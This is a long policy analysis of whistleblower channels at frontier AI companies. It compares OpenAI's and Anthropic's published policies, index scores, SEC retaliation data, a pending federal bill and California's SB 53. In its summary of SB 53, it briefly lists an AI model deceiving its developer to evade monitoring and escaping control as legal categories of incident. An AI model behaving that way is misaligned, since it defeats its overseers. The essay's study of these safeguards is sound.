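One item asks whether the company confirms receipt of a report in writing within seven days. The Future of Life Institute gave all eight companies in the winter edition a 0 on it. In its January 2026 policy, OpenAI said it aimed to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days, and the institute raised its score on the item to 10. The overall score is the average of five category averages, and the investigations category has five items, so this change added 10 ÷ 5 ÷ 5 = 0.4 to OpenAI's overall score. Its promise of an update within 30 days added another 0.4, through the item about feedback within three months. OpenAI's overall score rose by only 0.6, so changes on the other 27 items combined must have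 lowered it.

OpenAI's full 10 marks for acknowledgement were generous, because the company only aims to meet the deadline and sets none for safety concerns. An engineer who reports an outdated biological weapons test could wait weeks for a reply if Compliance treats her report as a safety concern, and OpenAI would still score 10. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google DeepMind chose the survey answer that includes acknowledgement within seven days, but it got 0 in both later editions.

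OpenAI's new policy also raised its score from 3 to 7 for the range of people it protects, and from 0 to 10 for protecting those who handle or support reports. Its score for monitoring for retaliation after a case stayed at 0, because the institute wants at least 12 months of monitoring and OpenAI offers only a possible check after 30 to 45 days.

After publishing its policy, Anthropic gained ten points on each of several items, including how easy the policy is to find and whether its investigators have enough expertise. But it fell from 10 to 0 for protecting people who go to the media when other routes fail or the danger is imminent. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic had claimed broad protection for disclosures to outsiders such as regulators and journalists. In 2026, the institute listed the published policy as its source for Anthropic and apparently found no such protection there. OpenAI's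 score on the same item fell from 10 to 5. Its policy discusses going to the media only in the appendix for the European Union, and says the law there may protect it in limited circumstances. This is good evidence for AIWI's side, because claims that had earned full marks in a survey scored lower once there was a text to check.

Companies can lose points by publishing. The Future of Life Institute scored Google DeepMind from its survey answers and placed it above OpenAI. The institute can't verify official reports, so it assumes they are truthful. Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the survey, which it hadn't done for the winter edition. Meta received 10 for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework, although it had told the institute that it was still developing the protocol for those reports.

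Some of the 2026 scores look wrong. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, even though its Integrity Line, according to its policy, lets the company communicate with reporters who stay anonymous. The institute had given it 10 in December. Restoring those points would raise OpenAI's total to 5.6. OpenAI also got 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although AIWI could not find one in the policy. The institute may have relied on OpenAI's survey answer that staff can report to a board member. Google DeepMind scored 10 on all four AI-specific items, yet its average for that category is listed as 9. With the correct average, its total would be 5.8, ahead of Anthropic's. The order of the top three therefore means very little. The gap between the top four and the other five is far too large to be explained by such errors, but it partly reflects which companies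 answer questions about themselves.

All eight companies scored 0 for effectiveness metrics in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition, and all nine did in 2026. To score well, a company would have to measure things such as outcomes, how long investigations take, retaliation and reporters' satisfaction. Anthropic had received 7 in the summer 2025 edition, then dropped to 0 and stayed there even after publishing its commitment to monitoring. A 0 may mean only that the institute found no evidence, so some companies could be keeping these figures privately.

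The policy scores don't directly determine the grades that get most of the attention. In 2026, seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, and those assigned to governance gave each company a letter grade. They decided for themselves how much weight to give the whistleblowing analysis relative to factors such as company structure and past treatment of critics. Anthropic got a B for governance and OpenAI a C, although their policies had nearly equal scores.

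### Whether comparison makes companies improve

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that companies had begun to take the index more seriously, and cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. But that openness consisted largely of survey answers and a code of conduct.

Anthropic published its policy five months after AIWI's campaign began. AIWI called it the first developer to do so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. However, California's governor had signed SB 53 in September, and that law requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, so Anthropic had a legal reason to make sure its policy complied. OpenAI says it had begun its revision before it received AIWI's feedback. The campaign may have influenced both companies, but the timing alone isn't enough evidence that it did.

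Other companies have responded badly. xAI, which scored lowest of the five American developers, did not answer the institute's survey in 2026, although it had answered every edition since the first. One company, which The Information did not name, responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Public comparison probably works best on companies that want a reputation for safety, which may not be the companies with the worst channels.

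### The case against publishing

The Anthropic employee who defended keeping the policy private said that releasing it would prove little about practice, take up staff time and lead to misreadings. Evidence from 2026 supports the point about practice. The institute's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta, for example, took Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, to arbitration over a non-disparagement agreement. An emergency ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces fines of $50,000 for each breach. Meta's policy score rose during the same period. The scoring did reflect part of the problem, since Meta got 0 on the item asking whether such agreements make an exception for safety concerns.

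The objection that publishing takes staff time is weaker. OpenAI's first published policy was three pages long, and a company has to write a clear version for its own employees anyway. Somebody still has to review the document before release and answer questions about it afterwards, so AIWI goes slightly too far when it claims that there is "no loss from transparency" because these policies contain procedures and legal guarantees, with no trade secrets.

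OpenAI's 0 for two-way reporting is probably a misreading, but anyone can check it against OpenAI's policy in a few minutes. Nobody outside Google can check whether Google DeepMind's scores are too low or too high.

Publication also shows when a company weakens its rules. For example, OpenAI now lists breaches of its own AI safety policies as misconduct only when they are intentional, and outsiders can see that this limit is new because both versions are public. A published deadline also helps the person making a report. If OpenAI hasn't acknowledged her misconduct report by the third business day, she and any lawyer she consults know that it has missed its own target.

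A company that fears being misread could instead show its policy to an outside auditor, who would publish an opinion on it. That would be better than nothing, but a job applicant would learn only that an auditor approved of the policy, not what deadlines it sets or whom it protects.

If a policy proves little about practice, companies can also publish evidence about practice, which AIWI asks for at Level 2. The company would still produce those figures and decide what to count and how to classify it. AIWI would therefore prefer regular independent audits, and offers to help companies find an auditor free of charge.

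## The case for a route the company does not control

An auditor can check how a company handles reports, but the reports still go to the company. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to this in the Right to Warn letter of 4 June 2024. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about their models' risks that outsiders don't, and have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They also said that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns except to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

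Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were then OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person employed at either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories made four demands. Companies should stop using contracts to forbid criticism about risks, and stop threatening the vested shares of people who voice it. They should provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Staff should be free to raise concerns openly, even with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

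In their last demand, the signatories conceded that once the anonymous process exists, people should try it before they publish anything confidential. They were therefore willing to start with an official channel, as long as it also reached people outside the company. OpenAI had announced a new Safety and Security Committee a week earlier, but many of its members already sat on the board, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. Reports to the company's Integrity Line still go to its own staff.

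The letter also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal activity, and that no law yet dealt with many of the risks that worried the signatories. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of a company that learns from a routine test that its new model can, with a bit of jailbreaking, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with its rivals, the company adds safeguards that employees think anyone could get round, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but an employee who told a government agency beforehand could not be sure that she had reported anything illegal, and might have no legal remedy if the company fired her.

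California's SB 53 now protects some reports of catastrophic risk. But Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the law defines such a risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. Bullock and Arnold imagined damage in the tens of millions of dollars, which is below the law's dollar threshold.

### The advice against reporting inside first

The National Whistleblower Center is warier of companies than the letter's signatories were. Its *Whistleblowers Should Avoid Internal Reporting Channels* tells employees to consult a lawyer before disclosing anything internally. It warns that many hotlines report to the company's general counsel, and that company lawyers have used attorney–client privilege to hide evidence that anyone complained.

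Its other reason is *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform law of 2010, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. An employee fired for reporting securities fraud only to her manager can still use the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but not Dodd-Frank's stronger protections. Allison Herren Lee, a former SEC commissioner who now works with a whistleblower law firm, said the ruling had created a "perverse incentive" to bypass the company, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90% of Corporate Retaliation Cases*.

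Retaliation is a serious risk for people who report misconduct, but some versions of this advice overstate it. Whistleblower Network News' *Reporting internally to corporate compliance programs* says that an internal report "will almost certainly result in retaliation and cover up attempts". In the National Business Ethics Survey, an American survey of employees, 21% of those who had reported misconduct experienced retaliation, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC Whistleblower Program Year in Review*.

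Lawyers who represent whistleblowers also have a financial interest in telling people to call a lawyer. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the center's board, is a founding partner of a firm that does this work. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Reporting Internally & Being Retaliated Against at Work* also tells employees to be careful with company lawyers, but it describes approaching the relevant manager constructively as the traditional best practice.

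If the engineer asks her question in the team chat and later reports anonymously, whether to the company or to a regulator, everyone in that chat can guess that the report came from her.

### Two figures on retaliation

In the two figures that AIWI attributes to the SEC, people who reported internally first account for 75% of successful cases and 95% of retaliation cases. Taken at face value, these figures give the relative risk of the two routes. Suppose that N people report, and that R of them suffer retaliation. The retaliation rate is 0.95R ÷ 0.75N among those who went to the company first and 0.05R ÷ 0.25N among the rest. R and N cancel when one rate is divided by the other:

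(0.95 / 0.75) ÷ (0.05 / 0.25) = 1.267 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 6.3

The two percentages describe different groups of people, so we can't conclude from them that reporting internally first makes retaliation about 6.3 times as likely.

AIWI's "75% of successful cases" is too broad. The figure comes from the SEC's *OWB 2021 Annual Report* (2021), by the staff of its Office of the Whistleblower, and applies only to insiders. The SEC granted awards to 108 people that fiscal year, and about 60% of them were current or former insiders. More than 75% of those insiders had raised their concerns internally, or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. That is roughly 45% of all recipients (0.6 × 0.75), and some of them may have told nobody at the company.

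The 95% figure matches one in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues. It probably doesn't come from the SEC, which by 2021 had brought only four enforcement actions over retaliation, too few to produce that percentage. Kohn and his co-authors, who worked at his law firm, collected decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank. In 19 of them, the employer was found on the merits to have retaliated illegally. The employee had reported only internally in 18 of those 19 cases, or 95%, and both internally and externally in the other.

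Nineteen cases are very few for a calculation like this. With the exact fraction, 18/19, the ratio is 6.0. If one of those 18 employees had gone straight to the government instead, the ratio would drop to 2.8. Kohn and colleagues also looked at a larger set of 102 cases, most of which had no ruling on whether the retaliation was illegal. In that set, 91% had reported only internally, 5% only externally and 4% both ways, so the pattern is not just a chance result of the 19 cases.

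The 75% figure is a bigger problem because it covers only people who received an SEC award. Most employees who complain to a manager never contact the SEC, so internal reporters probably make up a larger share of everyone who reports. If their share were 95%, the ratio would be 1, and reporting internally first would carry no extra risk.

Employee wins are also rare. Richard Moberly, a law professor, reviewed 491 whistleblower complaints filed with the U.S. Labor Department between 2002 and 2005, according to Treasury & Risk's *Some Employees Might Feel a Little Grumpy or Dopey* (2007). Employees won about 13 (3.6%) of the 361 cases that the department decided. Nobody knows whether employees who win resemble those who lose or never file.

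People can also report to the SEC anonymously through a lawyer, so an employer may never learn whom to punish. The ratio therefore can't show whether companies treat outside reports more leniently once they discover them. But for someone choosing where to report, anonymity is an advantage of going outside the company, for as long as it lasts.

The size of the extra risk is unknown, but individual cases show that an internal report can succeed and still harm the person who made it. In one case, a firm investigated itself after an employee's internal report and then disclosed the misconduct to the SEC. The employee received a negative performance review and a much smaller bonus, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Whistleblower Awarded $37 Million After Reporting Misconduct*. AI safety concerns that involve no securities violation wouldn't qualify for an SEC award.

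### Where insiders can report now

OpenAI's policy already directs staff to the California Attorney General's hotline. In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. She cited the state's data security law, federal law against hacking and her general civil powers. She also cited New York's RAISE Act, which will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents from 1 January 2027. Until then, the engineer's complaint about an outdated test would fall under none of the specific laws she cited, and James would have to rely on her general powers.

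The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, has also opened a whistleblowing channel. Ganz and Koch expect that American insiders might use it if no office in the United States has enough expertise.

The U.S. Justice Department can pay people who report crimes a share of the assets it seizes, but only for information it doesn't already have. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Debevoise, warns that this makes employees more likely to go to the department without telling their employer first. An employee who waits for an internal inquiry risks losing the reward if the company reports the misconduct before she does.

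A recipient also has to understand the report. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of employees at frontier AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded AIWI, and the article doesn't give the number of respondents. People who answer a whistleblower group's survey may also be more pessimistic than their colleagues. Still, a unanimous answer is hard to dismiss. California's attorney general has since announced that the office is hiring an AI expert.

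How much expertise an office needs depends on the complaint. A lawyer with no technical training could compare the safety framework with the test log and see that the company had tested the wrong version of the model. But the office would need access to the model, and people able to run the test, to find out whether six weeks of further training had made the model more dangerous. State attorneys general are therefore better placed to handle broken promises than dangers that break no law, although the Right to Warn signatories thought existing protection missed those dangers. The AI Office is the most likely of these recipients to have staff who can judge both kinds of complaint.

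Even an experienced agency has to choose which tips to pursue. The SEC received more than 12,200 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2021. It was tracking about 1,300 matters, some from earlier years, in which a tip had led to an inquiry or gone to staff on an existing one. Specific tips with documents were the most likely to reach an investigator. Several years can pass between a tip and an award, and by then an AI developer would have replaced the model the tip concerned.

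### The federal bill

Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report to the authorities, but it wouldn't give those authorities technical staff. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, written for the National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill, describes two kinds of protected report. One concerns security failures that could let others, such as foreign governments, steal AI technology. The other concerns violations of federal law involving AI, and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Protecting the second kind would close much of the gap that the Right to Warn letter described, because employees could report such a danger without showing that anyone had broken a law.

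Current and former employees and independent contractors could report to federal regulators, law enforcement or Congress, or internally to a supervisor or anyone at the company with authority to investigate. An employee would therefore not lose protection by going to her company first, which avoids the problem that *Digital Realty* created under Dodd-Frank.

The bill would stop employers from using contracts to make staff waive these rights and would limit their use of forced arbitration. A worker who proved retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site. According to Legal 500, workers would have six years to bring a claim, and the bill offers no rewards.

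Bullock and Arnold point out that the bill wouldn't protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and probably wouldn't protect reports of highly speculative future harms. They think these limits are sensible because a broader law could let a disgruntled employee take technical secrets to a competitor. But people who work on advanced AI often worry about harms nobody has seen yet, and an employer could call almost any such worry speculative.

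The bill has sponsors from both parties, including Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz (Senator Coons's office, 2025). *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for it.

Despite this support, Congress has not passed the bill. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September 2026 the window for Congress to act on AI before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Later that month, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes how senators from both parties used objections to block a range of other bills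 in their last week before the campaign. Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Another proposal in Congress could weaken the state routes. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the House version of the whistleblower bill, has also proposed a package that would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. The office of his co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, says the package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a vote in December. If Congress passed the package without equivalent whistleblower protections, insiders could have fewer safe routes than they do now.

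### Six people who went outside

AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes six named people who raised concerns at AI and technology companies.

| Insider | Company | Concern | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | A non-disparagement agreement for departing staff | Public scrutiny of exit agreements, and influence on SB 53 and the federal bill |
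| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Harm from products that the company knew about and concealed | Influence on the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act |
| Jack Poulson | Google | A censored search engine for China | Google ended the project |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Vehicle and workplace safety | A recall of 2 million vehicles and federal investigations |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | An image generator that made violent and sexualised pictures | Microsoft updated some safety features but kept the product on the market |
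| Timnit Gebru | Google | Executives' suppression of research on AI risks | An inquiry from Congress and changes to Google's AI ethics work |

AIWI concludes that all six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and that every company changed something. Poulson spent about a month asking Google for clarification before he resigned, and Gebru had her manager's approval for her research before executives blocked it. But AIWI's summary of Kokotajlo's case describes only his refusal to sign the exit agreement and mentions no earlier internal report.

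These cases can't show how often either route works. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22: the six above and 16 in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. It used public sources and didn't ask the companies for their side. Such a collection is unlikely to include an employee whose manager quietly fixed the problem, or one whose letter to a regulator went unanswered. The six cases do suggest that people who end up in the newspapers didn't necessarily rush to the press.

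It's also hard to tell how much effect these people had. AIWI says Haugen's testimony directly shaped the Digital Services Act, but the European Commission had proposed that law in December 2020, the year before she came forward. She may have influenced the final text, but not the decision to legislate. In Kokotajlo's case, AIWI itself says the direct link to policy is unknown.

Public pressure seems to have mattered at least as much as official channels. Krupski's reports went to American regulators, and Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. Poulson campaigned publicly, Kokotajlo first described his decision on the forum LessWrong, and Gebru's supporters gathered 7,000 signatures on an open letter. But Grassley's bill wouldn't protect someone who went to the press or the public.

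Most of the six suffered for speaking up. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares, or 85% of his family's net worth. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000, but was still out of work when AIWI published his story. Only one of the six still works for the company where the concern arose.

One of the anonymous cases resembles the engineer's. In April 2025 insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. Unlike readers of the press reports, an outside authority could have checked the second claim against the company's records.

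### The companies' reply

Companies had this argument with the SEC long before AI safety became an issue. According to SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, the Association of Corporate Counsel and 270 in-house lawyers urged the SEC to require people to report through internal compliance systems before going to the agency. Kohn answered that if senior managers condone the wrongdoing, an employee who can report only internally has no recourse.

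As a compromise, the SEC doesn't require an internal report but may increase the award of someone who makes one. The 75% figure shows that, under those rules, most successful insiders had raised the problem at work or believed that their superiors already knew, even though they could have gone straight to the government for up to 30% of the money it collected. Companies' fear that employees would stop using internal channels if they had an outside route therefore looks exaggerated, though not baseless. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted that the share of successful insiders who skipped the internal step was higher in 2021 than before.

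AI companies argue that outsiders lack context. That is a fair reason not to send every technical disagreement to a state attorney general, but it is a weak objection when the question is whether a company ran a test it had promised. OpenAI leaves staff free to go to public authorities, but the Right to Warn signatories also wanted staff to be able to raise concerns with an independent organisation that understands the technology.

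Ganz and Koch argue that companies improve their internal policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. The Mondaq briefing gives this some support. After James opened her portal, the briefing advised AI companies to check, among other things, that employees have "meaningful avenues" for raising safety concerns internally before they look elsewhere.

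## What may be reported, and who inside the company decides

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to give some of their staff an internal channel for reporting concerns. The law also determines which safety concerns an employee in the state can raise with legal protection. Its duties began on 1 January 2026 and depend on the size of the company and the job of the person who reports.

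### Whom SB 53 binds and protects

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. No frontier developer may punish a covered employee for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. Only large frontier developers must run an internal process for anonymous reports, publish a safety framework and comply with it.

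An engineer at a smaller frontier developer is therefore protected but not guaranteed a hotline. Before the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that small companies can build equally risky models and citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies the law binds, because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI large. Anthropic wasn't counted, though it had published a framework for complying with the law a month earlier.

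A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and this causes death, injury or loss of property
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
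- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The definition depends on the employee's job, so she doesn't have to wait for an incident. How many jobs it includes is unclear. LawAI says anyone who works on information security could qualify, because stolen weights are on the list, but a court might include only the safety team, or only the part that handles catastrophic risks. If the engineer who noticed the outdated test works on the product, she may not be covered.

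California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside that definition when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. They can tell a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. SB 53 widened this protection by giving companies new legal duties. Any employee can now report that a large developer broke its own safety framework, or that a company failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Covered employees are also protected when they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody broke a law.

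The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information that is already publicly accessible in similar form.

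These conditions exclude some serious dangers. LawAI notes that the definition doesn't cover the risk of a model carrying out a cyberattack at a person's direction, however much damage the attack could do. Hundreds of deaths might also be excluded if they happened separately. New York's existing whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to a single person.

Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that employees would have to show more than a good-faith belief in such a risk. This is true, but the law requires only "reasonable cause to believe", which LawAI considers a standard friendly to whistleblowers. Her broader worry is justified, because an employee still needs reasonable cause to believe in a danger of that size, and hardly anyone can estimate the number of victims for a new kind of model.

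The trade groups had the opposite complaint. They argued that existing law drew a clear line by protecting reports of illegal acts, whereas researchers can honestly disagree about what is dangerous. But Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 partly satisfies both sides by making a large developer's published framework legally binding. An employee who reports a breach can then compare the company's actions with the text of its framework.

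Contractors lost their protection late in the bill's passage. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists their removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The committee noted that the change left out auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could still argue in court that they are employees.

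### The internal process that the law requires

A covered employee of a large developer can use the anonymous process if she believes in good faith that the company is creating a danger of this kind or has violated SB 53's rules on safety and transparency. The company must update her every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. In practice, the company therefore needs a way to send her messages without learning who she is.

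At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If the employee has accused one of them, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person, but must still share it with the others. The law doesn't expressly forbid the company from informing the accused person, or specify who should investigate instead. A company could follow the text and still let an accused executive's deputy run the inquiry.

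LawAI found another weakness in the process. An employee needs only good faith to use it, but she needs reasonable cause to have a claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates. If she reports honestly on weak evidence and her name leaks, she may have no claim. The law also doesn't explicitly bar a company from trying to identify her, and the company will have fewer people to suspect if it opens the channel only to covered employees.

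SB 53 protects an internal report about a danger that breaks no law if the report goes to someone with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Read literally, this wording may exclude reports to a compliance officer whose job doesn't involve critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the law clearly protects people who are entitled to use the anonymous process, and a court may well agree. Until one does, an employee can reduce the risk by also sending the report to the attorney general.

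Developers must tell covered employees about these rights. They can either keep a notice posted at work and give new and remote staff an equivalent, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and have the employee acknowledge it. A company that wants to notify only covered employees has to decide who they are, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* assigns that decision to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. It would be simpler to notify everyone. OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict who may use the anonymous channel for SB 53 concerns, which AIWI took as a sign that OpenAI treats all its employees as covered.

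If a covered employee sues over retaliation, she must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. This would help an engineer who gets a poor review six months after her report, because her manager would have to justify it with strong evidence. She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether refusing it would frighten other employees. If she wins, the court may award her lawyers' fees.

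Luskin criticises SB 53 for not mentioning back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, and for permitting arbitration agreements. LawAI assumes that an employee who wins a case could claim damages. The law leaves California's other remedies in place, so the omission may matter less than Luskin fears, but an employee might need a long lawsuit to learn which remedies are available.

The state can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer counts as large. Breaking a published framework carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that retaliates against an employee for reporting a breach risks a far smaller fine for the retaliation than for the breach. Private lawsuits are likely to deter retaliation more than the fine does.

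### The skipped test under three sets of rules

Suppose the engineer's biological weapons test was only on an internal release checklist, and the company broke no law by testing a six-week-old version of the model. In the last column of the table, the only difference is that the company's published framework had promised the test.

| | May she report it? | Who may report it? | What must follow? | If the published framework promised the test |
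|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Yes, as an AI Safety Concern | Anyone working for OpenAI, including contractors | A review by Compliance and experts, and notice when it ends | It is also a possible violation of law, which calls for an investigation and normally an update within 30 days |
| Anthropic's channel for its framework | No, but she can use the general forum for safety concerns | Anthropic's staff | Nothing specified for the forum | Yes, with an investigation, a documented finding and a report to the board |
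| SB 53 | Only if she believes the release poses a catastrophic danger | Covered employees | Monthly updates, and quarterly sharing with officers and directors, if she uses a large developer's anonymous process | Any employee may report it as a violation, without showing any danger |

If no published promise applies, OpenAI is the most accommodating, because it lists gaps in red-teaming and launch processes among its examples of safety concerns. SB 53 covers harm from biological weapons, but an outdated test shows only that nobody has checked the current version, not that the model is dangerous. If the older version came close to the company's danger threshold, she has a good argument that six more weeks of training created a substantial danger, but her argument is weak if it was nowhere near. Even a protected report to the attorney general may achieve little, because LawAI found no clear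 mandate for that office to intervene when nobody has broken a law.

If a large developer promised the test in its framework, it has a legal duty to run the test. The engineer then does not need to be a covered employee or show that more than 50 people are at risk.

At Anthropic, how an employee can report a broken promise, and whether that promise created a legal duty, depends on which document contains it. If it is only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the employee could use the reporting channel, but the promise might not create a legal duty. The Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, would create that duty, but an employee reporting a breach of a promise found only there might have to use one of the company's other policies.

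SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, and their results, when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. If the release document implies that the company tested the version on sale when it didn't, the company may have violated the law even if no framework promised the test. The engineer should compare that document with the test log before concluding that the company did nothing illegal.

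A developer can narrow what its staff may report by promising less in its framework. SB 53 lists the subjects that a framework must address but lets the company set the standards. The company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. More than a year after the law passed, Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still listed the frameworks' level of detail among the choices facing California. On 18 November 2026 the state recommended further legislation that would include safety and security standards (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). If the legislature required particular tests, leaving one out of a framework would no longer deny these protections to staff who report that it was skipped.

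### Who should receive the report

An honest non-specialist inside the company could also check whether the engineer's test used the right version, but only experts could judge whether the extra training made the model more dangerous. Someone must then be able to order a new test or suspend the release.

| Recipient | Independence | Technical knowledge | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance team | Depends on whom it reports to | Mostly borrowed from experts | Can investigate and escalate |
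| Executive responsible for the safety framework | Weak if the complaint is about that executive's own decisions | Strong | Strong if the executive takes part in release decisions |
| Legal department | Weak, because it represents the company | Strong on law, weak on models | Strong influence through its advice |
| Board committee | Strong if its members are not managers | Usually weak | Strongest, because the board can overrule the chief executive |
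| Outside ombudsperson | Strong | Depends on who is appointed | Weak, usually limited to recommendations |
| Internal audit | Strong if it reports to the board | Needs specialists | Can demand records and report to the board |

How well Compliance can handle reports at OpenAI depends heavily on the experts it consults. AIWI couldn't tell from the policy whether these experts come from inside or outside the company, or how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. In its appendix for the European Union, OpenAI calls Compliance the "impartial function" that oversees reports, but it doesn't say this for staff elsewhere.

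Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would understand the engineer's complaint at once. That helps with a minor lapse, but if the officer approved the use of the old results, confirming the breach would mean admitting a mistake. Anthropic has reduced this problem by letting staff report to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer.

LawAI worries equally about channels run by an executive who could be the subject of a report and channels run by in-house lawyers. Mondaq's article for general counsel says they are well placed to coordinate the company's duties under SB 53, including the internal reporting process. They are a sensible choice for tracking deadlines and deciding whether a broken promise violates the law. But a clear written finding that the company broke its framework could be used against the company in a $1 million penalty case, so its lawyers have a reason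 to prefer a vague finding. They should advise whoever decides, but not make the decision themselves.

A complaint about the chief executive should go to a board committee, because nobody else inside the company can impose an outcome. For routine complaints, a committee is too slow and relies too much on what managers tell it. SB 53's quarterly reports could reach directors too late for a complaint like the engineer's, since a quarter is about twice as long as the six weeks of training that worried her.

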